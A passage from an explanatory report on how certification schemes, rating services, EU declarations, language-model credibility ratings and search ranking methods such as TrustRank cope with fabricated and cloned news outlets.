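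By 2026, more than 2,450 outlets in 131 countries were using the standard, according to a Journalism Trust Initiative notice about grants. Of these, 860 had published a transparency report and 140, fewer than 6%, had passed an audit. At an earlier count, 100 of 2,000 registered outlets had passed. A later Journalism Trust Initiative announcement reports more than 2,600 outlets and over 900 published reports. These totals mostly count newsrooms that have started filling in a form, so they don't measure how many outlets are trustworthy.

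Microsoft's search engine Bing, the digital newsstand Cafeyn and the European Broadcasting Union's news aggregator are among those that use the certification results, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative. Several donors also consider certification when they choose which outlets to support. CIMA (2023), a centre that studies support for independent media, points out that readers, platforms, advertisers and outlets all have to trust such schemes. Only 140 certificates exist worldwide, so a platform cannot treat the lack of one as a warning, but it can reasonably count one in an outlet's favour.

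### Claims that both sides confirm

Trust.txt is much cheaper. It is a plain text file that an outlet or association places at a standard location on its own website, where software can find it. JournalList, an American nonprofit, developed the format. An outlet lists the associations it belongs to in its file, and an association lists its members. Other lines can identify an outlet's owner, the sites that an owner controls and the outlet's social media accounts.

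Suppose the Mapleton Herald's file names the state press association. Software can compare it with the association's file.

| The Herald's file names the association | The association's file names the Herald | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both sides confirm the membership |
| Yes | No | The Herald may have made it up |
| No | Yes | The association's list may be out of date, or the association may be borrowing the Herald's name |

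An outlet can claim anything in its own file, but it cannot edit the association's. Suppose 60% of 1,000 honest outlets and 60% of 100 fabricated ones claim to belong to the association. Fabricated outlets make up 60 of the 660 claimants, or 9.1%, the same share as among all 1,100 outlets, so the claim alone doesn't help identify the fabricated ones. Now suppose the association's file lists the 600 honest claimants and, by mistake, one fabricated outlet. Only 0.2% of the outlets with a confirmed claim are then fabricated.

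The second figure depends entirely on the association. An operator with 300 sites could invent a Heartland Publishers' Guild, list all 300 as members and have each site name the guild. Software would find 300 memberships that both sides confirm, and the operator would need only a few minutes and one more domain. A checker therefore has to start with associations whose standing she already knows and work outwards from them.

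The system works well against clones because a press association's file lists each member's web address, so the imitation Daily Express could not match the real paper's entry. Expired domains are harder to catch. If an association had left the Ashland Daily Tidings' address in its file after the paper closed, the new operator could have confirmed the membership by adding a single line.

Trust.txt also cannot force anyone to reveal an owner. Metric Media's companies could list all their sites, list some of them or publish no file. But an honest outlet can adopt trust.txt with very little effort, and the format uses the vetting that associations already do when they admit members.

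### What an outlet tells the platforms in Europe

Article 18 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) gives recognised news outlets a legal benefit. It has applied since August 2025 to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Pitz reports in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (2026) that the European Commission considers seven platforms to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

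An outlet declares to each platform that it meets certain conditions. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must warn the outlet, give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before removing a post or reducing its visibility for breaking the platform's own rules. The platform still makes the final decision. It does not have to give the warning for illegal content, for measures that protect children, or for steps it takes against serious risks to society under the EU's Digital Services Act.

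| What the outlet declares | Who might expose a false answer |
|---|---|
| It is a media provider and publishes the required details of its owners | Anyone who checks company registers or media ownership databases |
| It is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties and foreign states | Investigative journalists, or officials who impose sanctions |
| A regulator oversees it, or it follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation | The regulator or press council |
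| It publishes no AI-generated content without human review or editorial control | Former staff, or outsiders who find leftover prompts |
| Its legal name and contact details, and those of its regulator or press council | The platform, by writing to them |

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a form with boxes to tick, an electronic signature and a test to exclude bots. Outlets may attach evidence, but a platform should not reject a declaration because it came without any or because the platform dislikes the outlet's posts. These limits stop a platform from using paperwork to avoid protecting a newspaper it finds inconvenient, but they also let an operator apply with little effort.

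The main check is whether an outlet has a regulator or follows a recognised code. A platform that reasonably doubts this, for example because the outlet is missing from a public register, should ask the regulator or press council named in the form. If that body confirms the claim and the other conditions hold, the platform should accept the declaration at once.

Platforms should also publish all the declarations they receive in machine-readable form. Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can then look for false ones and report them. The platform should ask the regulator or press council to confirm any problem they report. Researchers could also compare declarations in bulk, for example by searching for 40 "independent" outlets with the same contact address, much as the Tow Center searched for shared analytics identifiers.

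A cloned outlet would need a more careful check. Suppose someone copies Der Spiegel, as the Doppelganger campaign did, and declares the copy's account under the magazine's name. If the platform asks the German Press Council only whether Der Spiegel accepts the council's code, the council would correctly say yes. The platform also has to check whether Der Spiegel controls the account, for example by contacting the magazine at an address from an independent source.

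The requirement for human review of AI content is weaker than it looks, because an outlet could claim to meet it by having one person glance at 300 articles a day. A press council can confirm that an outlet follows its code, but it will rarely know who read which articles before publication.

### Does the protection shelter impostors?

While the Act was under negotiation, Wikimedia, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups warned that manipulative outlets could obtain the special status and distort public debate. The false story about the German chancellor drew millions of views within days, so if a declared outlet had posted it and the platform had been required to wait 24 hours before removing it, much of the damage would already have been done.

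That example also shows that the advantage would be limited, because the story spread through many separate posts and the protection covers only the accounts that an outlet declares. The influencers who shared it would have received no warning period unless they could pass as media providers themselves. The operator would also have to publish a legal name, name an overseer and leave a false statement where anyone could find it. This would probably not be worthwhile for a network that relies on keeping its ownership unclear. A pink slime publisher with a real company and editor but a hidden sponsor would have more to gain.

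Under Article 18, a declared outlet could at least object before a platform mistakenly removed a report or blocked its account. Both have happened. In 2021 Facebook and Instagram removed a report by Monitor, a German public television programme, about the racist attack in Hanau, and gave the programme no further explanation. In 2023 X briefly blocked the account of Frontal21, another German investigative programme, officially because of a problem with proof of age.

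Publishers wanted stronger protection. The German publishers' association argued that platforms should be allowed to block journalism only if it was illegal, and European media groups later asked for regulators or press councils to make the final decision. Either proposal would have made a false declaration much more valuable. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) objects instead that the Act leaves the procedure to the platforms and so risks strengthening their power over journalism.

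Many outlets struggled even to apply. According to Bergmann's *Lost and found* (2026), some platforms' forms were almost impossible to find six months after the rule took effect. Meta let an organisation tick a few boxes for all its accounts at once. YouTube required a separate declaration for each account, TikTok asked for a Word document by email, and X used a Google form. Snapchat had not started. Bergmann works for the European Broadcasting Union, which lobbied for its members' interests, but anyone could check these details.

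By September 2026 the platforms had published their first reports on how often they still intervened, though Pitz considers the figures incomplete. Bergmann told Pitz that platforms were still removing content and secretly reducing its visibility, especially TikTok, which denied it. But neither the broadcasting union nor four other media organisations could name a case in which a platform had removed a declared outlet's post without following the rules. That doesn't rule out hidden reductions in visibility, which are hard to prove from outside. The critics' fear of impostors is equally hard to assess until somebody examines the published declarations systematically.

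### When a government decides who counts as press

A government that issues press credentials can also set conditions for keeping them. In October 2025 the US Department of Defense told reporters with Pentagon passes to sign new rules. The rules allowed it to treat journalists as security risks for soliciting information it had not authorised for release, even if that information was unclassified. Officials said the rules were a reasonable way to protect a military headquarters. Journalists replied that asking officials for unauthorised information was a normal part of reporting.

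Almost every large news organisation refused to sign, including the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times, The Washington Post, CNN and Fox News. So did Newsmax, a conservative channel friendly to the administration, so the refusal is hard to call partisan. Their reporters handed in their passes on October 15. One America News, another conservative channel, accepted the rules.

A week later the department announced a new press corps of more than 60 journalists. Their outlets included LindellTV, founded by Donald Trump's ally Mike Lindell, and The Gateway Pundit, the site from which DC Weekly had copied many of its stories. This does not make the new outlets fabricated, since readers can find out who runs them. But a search engine that used Pentagon passes as a reputation signal would have counted the Associated Press as accredited in September and unaccredited in November, although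 its newsroom had not changed.

The New York Times sued in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled for the newspaper, holding that important parts of the policy were unconstitutional. American reporters could challenge the policy in an independent court and could keep publishing without a pass.

Tut.by, the most popular news site in Belarus, registered as an official media outlet in 2019. After it covered the mass protests against the 2020 presidential election, the information ministry got a court to cancel its media status. Its reporters lost the legal rights of journalists, such as the right to cover demonstrations as press. The following May, the authorities raided its offices, arrested staff and blocked the site. The register had accurately listed Tut.by as a media outlet, and the government used it to withdraw official recognition from a real newsroom.

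Registers become more dangerous when money depends on them. Turkish law requires public bodies to place official notices in newspapers, and a state agency decides which papers qualify. Newspapers depend on the income from these notices, and the agency repeatedly suspended them for papers critical of the government. In 2022 Turkey's Constitutional Court found that these penalties had violated press freedom. If search rankings or advertising depended on a government list of real news outlets, officials could punish a critical website by removing it from the list, without banning it.

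Article 18 reduces this risk by letting an outlet name a press council or another self-regulatory system instead of a state regulator. The risk remains because some countries have no strong press council, and a regulator loyal to the government could readily confirm pro-government outlets. Governments have also objected to EU involvement in media regulation. Hungary challenged the whole Act in court, arguing that it lacked a proper legal basis and exceeded the EU's powers, according to Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups that submitted arguments in the case.

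### What accreditation costs a small newsroom

Independent bodies are harder for a government to control, but they need funding for their checks. They also tend to define a news outlet by the features of established ones.

| Accreditation | Subject of the check | Main obstacle for a newsroom in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| French press card | The journalist | Journalism has to be her main paid work |
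| Congressional daily gallery | The journalist and the outlet | 18 months of publication and a full-time correspondent in Washington |
| Event pass | Usually the journalist | Very little |
| Press council | The outlet | Membership fees and time to handle complaints |
| JTI certificate | The outlet | The audit fee and up to several weeks of preparation |
| Article 18 declaration | The outlet's own statement | It needs a regulator or a recognised code |

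A teacher who reports on the village council in the evening will probably not qualify for a French press card, even if nobody else covers the council. IPTC's list of verified publishers names no local newspaper, so it doesn't help her either. A content farm with a registered company and two salaried editors could meet more of these formal requirements than she can.

An association could do better by using checks that the teacher could pass easily but a network would struggle with. It could meet her in person, telephone two people she has quoted and ask the council's clerk whether she attends meetings. That might take a member of staff half a day. To pass the same checks, a network would have to find a different reporter with real local contacts for every title. The association could then list her as a provisional member in its trust.txt file until she had a longer record.

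Newsrooms under political pressure need accreditation from a body their own government does not control. Publika, a Georgian news site, recently obtained certification under the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) "despite a challenging media environment", in the JTI's words. The Georgian government can make the site's work harder, but it cannot cancel the certificate. The JTI also allows newsrooms to leave sensitive details out of the public JTI report where disclosure would endanger staff or sources.

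## Can rating services and public lists keep up?

An outlet has to apply for most kinds of accreditation, but anyone can rate it without its consent. A rating also saves readers from checking a site themselves, since one person can spend hours looking into it and thousands can then see the result in a second. Whether ratings work against fabricated outlets depends on what raters look for and how quickly they can assess a site.

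### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on nine pass-or-fail criteria. An analyst assesses the site and asks it for comment on any likely failure. A senior editor and the co-chief executives review every rating before publication.

The table applies the criteria to the imaginary Mapleton Herald. Suppose the site is six months old, carries no advertising and rewords accurate local stories without credit. Its owner names her real company, but the editor and the twelve reporters don't exist.

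| Criterion | Points available | Analyst believes the staff page | Analyst finds the staff are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids publishing significant false content | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
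| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names its writers and gives details about them | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **82** | **72** |

NewsGuard rates sites scoring 75 to 99 "Generally Credible" and those scoring 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". On this reading, the Herald loses only ten points for inventing an entire newsroom. A real analyst might well be harsher. Deciding that the staff page is itself seriously misleading, for example, would lower the score to 50, which is in the unreliable range. NewsGuard also keeps a separate list of AI content farms. But the nine criteria mainly measure how a site behaves, and a site can behave well until it publishes a planted story.

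The scheme puts little burden on an honest newsroom. NewsGuard doesn't charge publishers for a rating, and it gives a site less than a year old the points for corrections if it finds no clear errors. After that, a site has to publish at least one correction a year. A careful village newsletter could lose 12.5 points for having nothing to correct, while the Herald's owner could get those points by inventing a small mistake and correcting it. Anonymity hurts a publisher much less here than on IPTC's list of verified publishers. NewsGuard says an otherwise excellent newsroom that hides its reporters' names for their safety will get 95, and acknowledges this as a weakness of the system.

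### Wikipedia's list and the judgement of crowds

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list, called "perennial sources", of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They rate them as generally reliable, generally unreliable or disputed, and discourage almost all use of the worst, which they call deprecated. The Daily Mail became the first well-known newspaper in that group in 2017. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, so readers can see the reasons and reopen the debate.

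A source normally needs at least two substantial discussions, or one formal request for comment, to get onto the list. The list therefore has only a few hundred entries, mostly for outlets that people already cite often. According to the list's introduction, a missing source is one that has not been discussed repeatedly. A site that CopyCop registered last month and an honest newsroom that opened last month will almost certainly both be missing.

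Ordinary readers can also rate outlets. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.)

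The crowd did much worse when the researchers counted only the ratings of people who knew the site. Much of its apparent skill came from distrusting unfamiliar names. That works well in a sample where most unfamiliar sites are bad, but an honest newcomer would get the same low rating as a fabricated outlet. A revived newspaper would get a higher rating because its name is familiar. A platform would also have to choose the raters itself, since a site's operator could flood an open vote with accounts.

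### How far the ratings agree

Expert raters mostly agree. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in 2023 and found a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent American rating site (cited in Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*). Lin's team combined the six sets into one list of 11,520 sites.

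Yang and Menczer (2023) used that list to test nine language models in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, a study they later updated with models from 2024. They gave each model only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1.

| Raters compared | Sites | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced crowd and fact-checkers | 60 | 0.90 |
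| NewsGuard and MBFC | Sites that both had rated | 0.81 |
| Nine language models with one another | 3,077 | 0.79 |
| Nine language models and human experts | 3,077 | 0.50 |

The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the experts' ratings, probably because the models were trained on similar text. Asking three chatbots about an outlet therefore does not produce three independent opinions. The 3,077 sites were the only ones that all nine models rated. Larger models more often replied that they did not know a site, especially an obscure one, while smaller models more often guessed. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials. A site like the California Courier, which shares its name with an established paper, could benefit from that kind of mistake.

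Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 home pages instead. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They were less consistent on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected a third of these. Two of the models often gave "local news" as a reason for trusting a site, although pink slime sites pose as local news outlets.

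Two students at the University of California, Berkeley, Sam Grotenstein and Alex Forman, tested this weakness more directly by asking ChatGPT about more than 1,900 local news sites, some real and some pink slime. It rated the pink slime sites lower than the real ones but still gave them an average of 7 out of 10 for trustworthiness. The students' summary omits the average for the real sites, so the size of the gap is unclear, but a reader who sees a 7 will probably take it as approval. The result is disappointing because the Tow Center's list of Metric Media sites had been public for years.

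### Judging an outlet the model has never met

A model can't remember anything about a site that is newer than its training data, but it can read the articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that does this without seeing the site's name. It uses a language model to classify each article as factual, mixed or misleading, with evidence from a Google search, and to look for bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. Recent articles count for more:

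weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the same year as the newest article has a weight of 1, and an article from nine years earlier has a weight of 0.1. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the totals, then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

The researchers tested the system on 60 sites with articles published after the release of its language model, Llama 3.3. Half of the sites were newer than the model. The system matched MBFC's rating for 92% of the 60 sites. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, matched only 56% when it relied on its training alone, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Models also sometimes generated false information about unfamiliar sites. Google's Gemma 3 described one low-credibility site as the home page of a California food charity with a four-star rating.

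In a small test, software could judge the articles on a site it had never encountered. But its decision tree relied most on the share of articles that were factual and the share that were free of propaganda. CopyCop's unused sites would probably do well on both, since they carry months of reworded ordinary news. The system rated Fox News, which MBFC rates low, as highly credible because the data contained only one of its articles, a neutral one. It made no mistakes about sites with eight or more articles, but an operator can publish eight harmless stories in minutes. The results don't show what a current model could do with an hour to search company registers and web archives, as a human analyst might.

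Cloned outlets pose a different problem because they use a real outlet's name. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six neutral articles, changing only the masthead, and asked a small model that can read images whether it was looking at a credible news source. The odds favoured "yes" by about 560 to 1 under The New York Times' masthead and "no" by about 100 to 1 under the National Enquirer's.

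The question was about the source, so relying on the masthead made sense. But when the researchers put good names on badly sourced articles, the name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. In tests on seven models, a name, a logo or a web address could outweigh an article's content, though the strength of the effect varied between models. A named author could not, so an invented byline may influence readers more than it influences software. The masthead also tended to have more influence on larger models. Software would therefore give an imitation Daily Express the real newspaper's rating unless it first checked that the site was genuine.

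### The backlog

Suppose N new sites appear each week and reviewers can assess R of them. If N is larger than R, the number of sites waiting after t weeks is

backlog = (N − R) × t

and a site that joins the end of the queue waits backlog / R weeks.

A service with 12 analysts who each assess five sites a week has an R of 60. If N is 100, then after a year 2,080 sites are waiting and a new arrival will wait about 35 weeks. NewsGuard's count of new AI content farms, which includes only those it found, implies 70 to 115 a week. If operators double their output to 200 sites a week, the backlog after a year reaches 7,280 and the wait more than two years. The extra 100 domain names cost the operators about $1,000 a week, while the service would need 28 more analysts to keep up. Assessing CopyCop's 35 American-themed sites, all registered on one day, would have taken the service more than half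 a week.

Software can shorten the queue. NewsGuard compiles its list of content farms by using a Pangram Labs detector to flag sites with a lot of AI-generated text, then having its analysts remove false positives. If confirming a flagged site takes a fifth as long as a full assessment, the 12 analysts can handle 300 a week. But they are then answering an easier question, whether a site publishes undisclosed AI text, and they may never find out who owns it.

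Reviewers can also start with the most-read sites, so that those not yet reviewed matter less. This makes sense for advertising farms, which need visitors to make money. It is less effective against a site that nobody reads until it publishes one planted story. The false story about the German chancellor got its 7.8 million views in four days, so a service that took even a week to assess each new site would have been too late.

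### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist lets through sites still in the review queue, while an allowlist shuts them out. Suppose that 10 of the 100 new sites each week are honest, the other 90 are fabricated, and the reviewers make no mistakes. In a year, they assess 3,120 of the 5,200 new sites, or 60%.

| After one year | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated outlets that get through | 1,872 | 0 |
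| Honest new outlets shut out | 0 | 208 |

The allowlist makes far fewer mistakes, but only because most new sites in the example are fakes, and each mistake does more damage. An honest newsroom that stays invisible for 35 weeks may run out of money, whereas an operator of fake sites who loses one has hundreds of others. If the reviewers misjudge 5% of the fakes they see, about 140 fakes get onto the allowlist, and its approval makes them more convincing.

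A list can avoid some of this by treating unrated sites as unknown. Microsoft's guide for teachers using NewsGuard's ratings in its Search Coach tool says that an unrated site is not necessarily bad and may just have a smaller audience. It also says that NewsGuard had rated just over 7,000 sites, which were responsible for about 95% of the news people shared online in five countries. An allowlist of that size would barely affect most people's reading, but nearly all the harm would fall on the remaining 5%, where honest newcomers and most fabricated outlets start out.

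Honest new outlets could also ask for an early review, on condition that the reviewer meets a local reporter. Most content farms would probably not apply, so reviewers would have a much shorter queue.

### Judging operators instead of sites

The backlog grows because operators can make sites faster than reviewers can read them, so it may help to count operators rather than sites. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites that Jean-Marc Manach found, and NewsGuard linked hundreds of the content farms it identified to one operation, Storm-1516.

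Suppose the 90 fabricated sites each week come from three operators, 30 from each, and that investigating an operator takes ten times as long as assessing a site. The three investigations take as much work as 30 assessments. The ten honest sites bring the total to 40, well below the 60 that the analysts can manage. If each operator doubles its output, the analysts have little extra work, provided they can still link the new sites to the old ones.

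Judging sites as a group depends on knowing which ones share an operator, and the evidence for that can mislead. An operator can pay to keep his sites separate, while honest newsrooms can look like a network because they use the same supplier. A reviewer who condemns a whole group on such evidence could harm dozens of honest outlets at once.

The rule should apply in only one direction. A new site from an operator who has already run 50 fabricated ones deserves suspicion from its first day, but a new title from an approved owner should still get its own review. Otherwise, an owner could use one good newspaper to get 300 fabricated ones approved.

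### Do readers act on the labels?

Ratings have an effect only if people or software use them. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 Americans in the early summer of 2020, encouraged a randomly chosen group to install the extension, and had browsing records for 968 participants.

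After about three weeks, the researchers could not detect any average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. The labels also did not make people noticeably better at recognising popular false claims about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement, and the sample was large enough to rule out even small improvements. The people who had read the most misinformation appeared to switch to better sources, but the researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from a small part of the sample.

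The two results are consistent because most Americans seldom visit unreliable sites. Most participants therefore had little to change, and an average over everyone would hide an improvement among the few who visit such sites often. Those few most need the labels, but they may be the least likely to install them outside an experiment. The experiment also relied on existing ratings, so it gives little idea of how people would treat a new site without one.

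Newer experiments are more encouraging, though they measure what people do in a single session. Celadin and colleagues (2023), in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, showed Americans headlines with or without a one-to-five-star rating of the source. The ratings made them less willing to share false headlines. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, gave accounts a credibility score in a simulated social network with 415 participants. People then believed and shared fewer false posts and reported more of them. In both experiments the ratings were always visible, and false posts were far more common than they are in most users' normal experience. The results suggest a platform could achieve more by showing ratings to everyone than by leaving people to install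 them.

### The charge of bias and the dispute with US regulators

The more influential a rating is, the more reason a poorly rated outlet has to fight it. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media and of going easy on major left-leaning outlets. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the US communications regulator, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports both accusations. In a court complaint, NewsGuard (2026) replied that its ratings are non-partisan and follow published criteria, and that the Constitution would forbid the government from correcting them even if they were biased.

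Published criteria don't rule out bias, because analysts still have to decide what counts as "egregiously misleading". That decision can be worth up to 40 points, because a site that fails on false content can fail on responsible reporting for the same reason. But a lower average score for conservative outlets would not prove bias, because outlets may differ in how many false stories they publish. Agreement between expert raters is limited evidence of fairness, because they could share the same prejudices. Pennycook and Rand's result is more helpful, because both Republicans and Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than fake or extremely partisan ones, though the gap was smaller among Republicans.

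Replacing the analysts with language models would not settle the argument. Loru and colleagues found that, among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models were much more likely to call right-leaning sites unreliable than centrist or left-leaning ones. A fairer test of NewsGuard would have analysts from different political backgrounds rate the same articles without knowing where they came from.

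The FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, including its methods, its communications and the names of everyone it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism. The FTC denied that. It had also approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

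In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a group of states acted against what they called collusion among the largest advertising agencies. Three of the agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that these three may no longer steer advertisers' money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. It also withdrew similar demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, two other groups that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

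NewsGuard said the settlement made matters worse by cutting it off from more customers. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's restrictions for now because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the company appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that it argued its case before the appeals judges on October 6. The judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

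NewsGuard can still publish its ratings, and advertisers can still ask for them. But the restrictions may make it harder for an agency to block content farms by default, since identifying one involves judging a site's journalistic standards.

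## How do search engines, chatbots and advertisers judge an outlet?

Most readers never look up an outlet's rating. They see the outlets that a search engine, a phone's news feed or a chatbot selects, and advertising software determines which of those outlets earn money. These systems judge millions of sites without human analysts, so they rely on signals that software can collect: links from other sites, readers' behaviour, and files that publishers and advertising companies post about one another.

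### Counting links

Google's founders built their search engine around PageRank, which treats a link as a vote for the site it leads to. A vote counts for more if it comes from a site with many votes of its own, and for less if that site links to many others. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a site p as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

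where the sum covers every site q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to, N is the total number of sites, and α is usually 0.85.

The last term gives every site a small score just for existing. An operator can therefore create hundreds of sites and use links to pass their scores to one favoured site. Search specialists call such a group a link farm.

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, explains why identities that are easy to create cause this kind of trouble in general. The paper discusses networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. A system that needs three independent copies may put all three on one attacker's machine because it cannot detect that three identities have the same owner.

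Douceur's proofs show how an attacker can get around the obvious defences. If every newcomer has to do work that uses up resources, an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can present 50 identities. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources and present any number. If three members have to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system cannot realistically prevent such attacks without a trusted authority that checks whether identities belong to different parties.

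So the number of sites that link to an outlet means little unless those sites are known to have different owners. The invented Heartland Publishers' Guild in the earlier example exploited the weakness of vouching. The result about testing newcomers one at a time matters for auditors, because an operator could present the same woman as Mapleton's reporter in March and as another town's reporter in April.

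### Starting from sites that people have checked

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, supplies the missing authority. People examine a small set of sites and pick out the good ones, called seeds. Software then spreads trust from the seeds along their links:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

The only change from PageRank is the last term. If there are k seeds, d(p) is 1/k for each of them and zero for every other site, so the other sites can get trust only through links. Trust weakens with distance from the seeds, because each step multiplies it by 0.85 and divides it among all the sites a page links to. The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

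Suppose the only seed is a public broadcaster that links to two regional newspapers. One of the newspapers, the Valley Courier, links to a village newsletter. An operator runs 100 fabricated sites, 99 of which praise and link to the hundredth, the Mapleton Herald, which links back to them all. There is also an honest new site that nobody links to. The scores in the table are scaled so that an unlinked site has a PageRank of 1 and the broadcaster has a TrustRank of 1.

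| Site | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after the Courier links to the Herald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valley Courier | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Village newsletter | 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mapleton Herald | 307 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Each of the other 99 fabricated sites | 3.6 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Honest new site | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under PageRank, the Herald ranks well above every other site, though the gap would be smaller on the real web, where honest sites have many more links. Under TrustRank, the 100 fabricated sites score zero, however often they link to one another, because no trust reaches the group from outside.

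Then a Courier reporter links to the Herald. The Courier's trust of 0.425 is now split between the newsletter and the Herald, which get 0.85 × 0.425 / 2 = 0.18 each. The Herald's trust flows to its sister sites and back, losing 15% each way. Its final score h therefore satisfies h = 0.18 + 0.85² × h, which gives 0.65, higher than the Courier's own 0.425.

A single partner site would have given the Herald the same 0.65, so the other 99 sites don't explain this. TrustRank removes the advantage of owning many sites, but the operator still gains a lot from one careless link. A reporter who links to the Herald while exposing it helps it just as much, unless the newspaper marks the link as one that search engines should ignore. Someone who buys a defunct newspaper's domain may acquire dozens of useful links at once.

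Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Gyöngyi examined 1,250 candidates and accepted only 178 as seeds, each controlled by an identifiable body such as a government office, university or company. The researchers then sorted the sites into 20 groups by TrustRank score, did the same by PageRank score, and checked a sample from each group. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

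"Spam" here meant sites built to mislead search engines, so the test doesn't show how TrustRank would handle a fabricated newspaper that good sites had cited by mistake. It does show that TrustRank disadvantages new sites. About 13 million of the sites, or 43%, had no links from other sites, and all of them scored zero unless they were seeds. A newsroom in its first month would be in this group. The researchers considered the zero scores acceptable because such sites ranked low in search results anyway.

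### What Google says it looks for

The 2004 TrustRank paper came from Stanford and Yahoo and does not describe Google's present system. Google's public guide to its ranking systems lists a much-altered form of PageRank as one of many systems, but does not list TrustRank. For news, Google says its ranking factors include relevance, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, location and language, but it does not publish their weights.

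Google is more specific about what it forbids. It added three of the rules below to its spam policies in March 2024, partly in response to sites filled with machine-written text.

| Google's rule | What it covers | Difficulty with fabricated outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency in news | Publishers should give dates, bylines, contact details and information about the authors and the company behind the site | An operator can invent most of this |
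| Deceptive practices | Sites may not impersonate others or hide who owns them or what they are for | Someone has to discover the real owner first |
| Scaled content abuse | Nobody may mass-produce pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with or without AI | Google has to infer the operator's purpose |
| Expired domain abuse | Nobody may buy a lapsed domain mainly to exploit its old ranking with content of little value | The operator can claim to be reviving the paper |
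| Site reputation abuse | An established site may not carry outsiders' pages that exploit its ranking | The rule may not apply if the operator buys the whole site |

Google's spam rules depend on purpose. Google doesn't penalise a page just because AI wrote it, and it accepts that someone may put a worthwhile new site on an old domain. This protects an honest AI newsroom, but it means Google has to judge why a site was made, which is harder than checking whether a domain has changed hands.

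The rules can also affect real newspapers. Many earn money from shopping or voucher pages that partners supply, and some complained that Google was demoting these pages as "site reputation abuse". The European Commission opened an investigation into the demotions in November 2025. Google argued that the policy protected users from spam.

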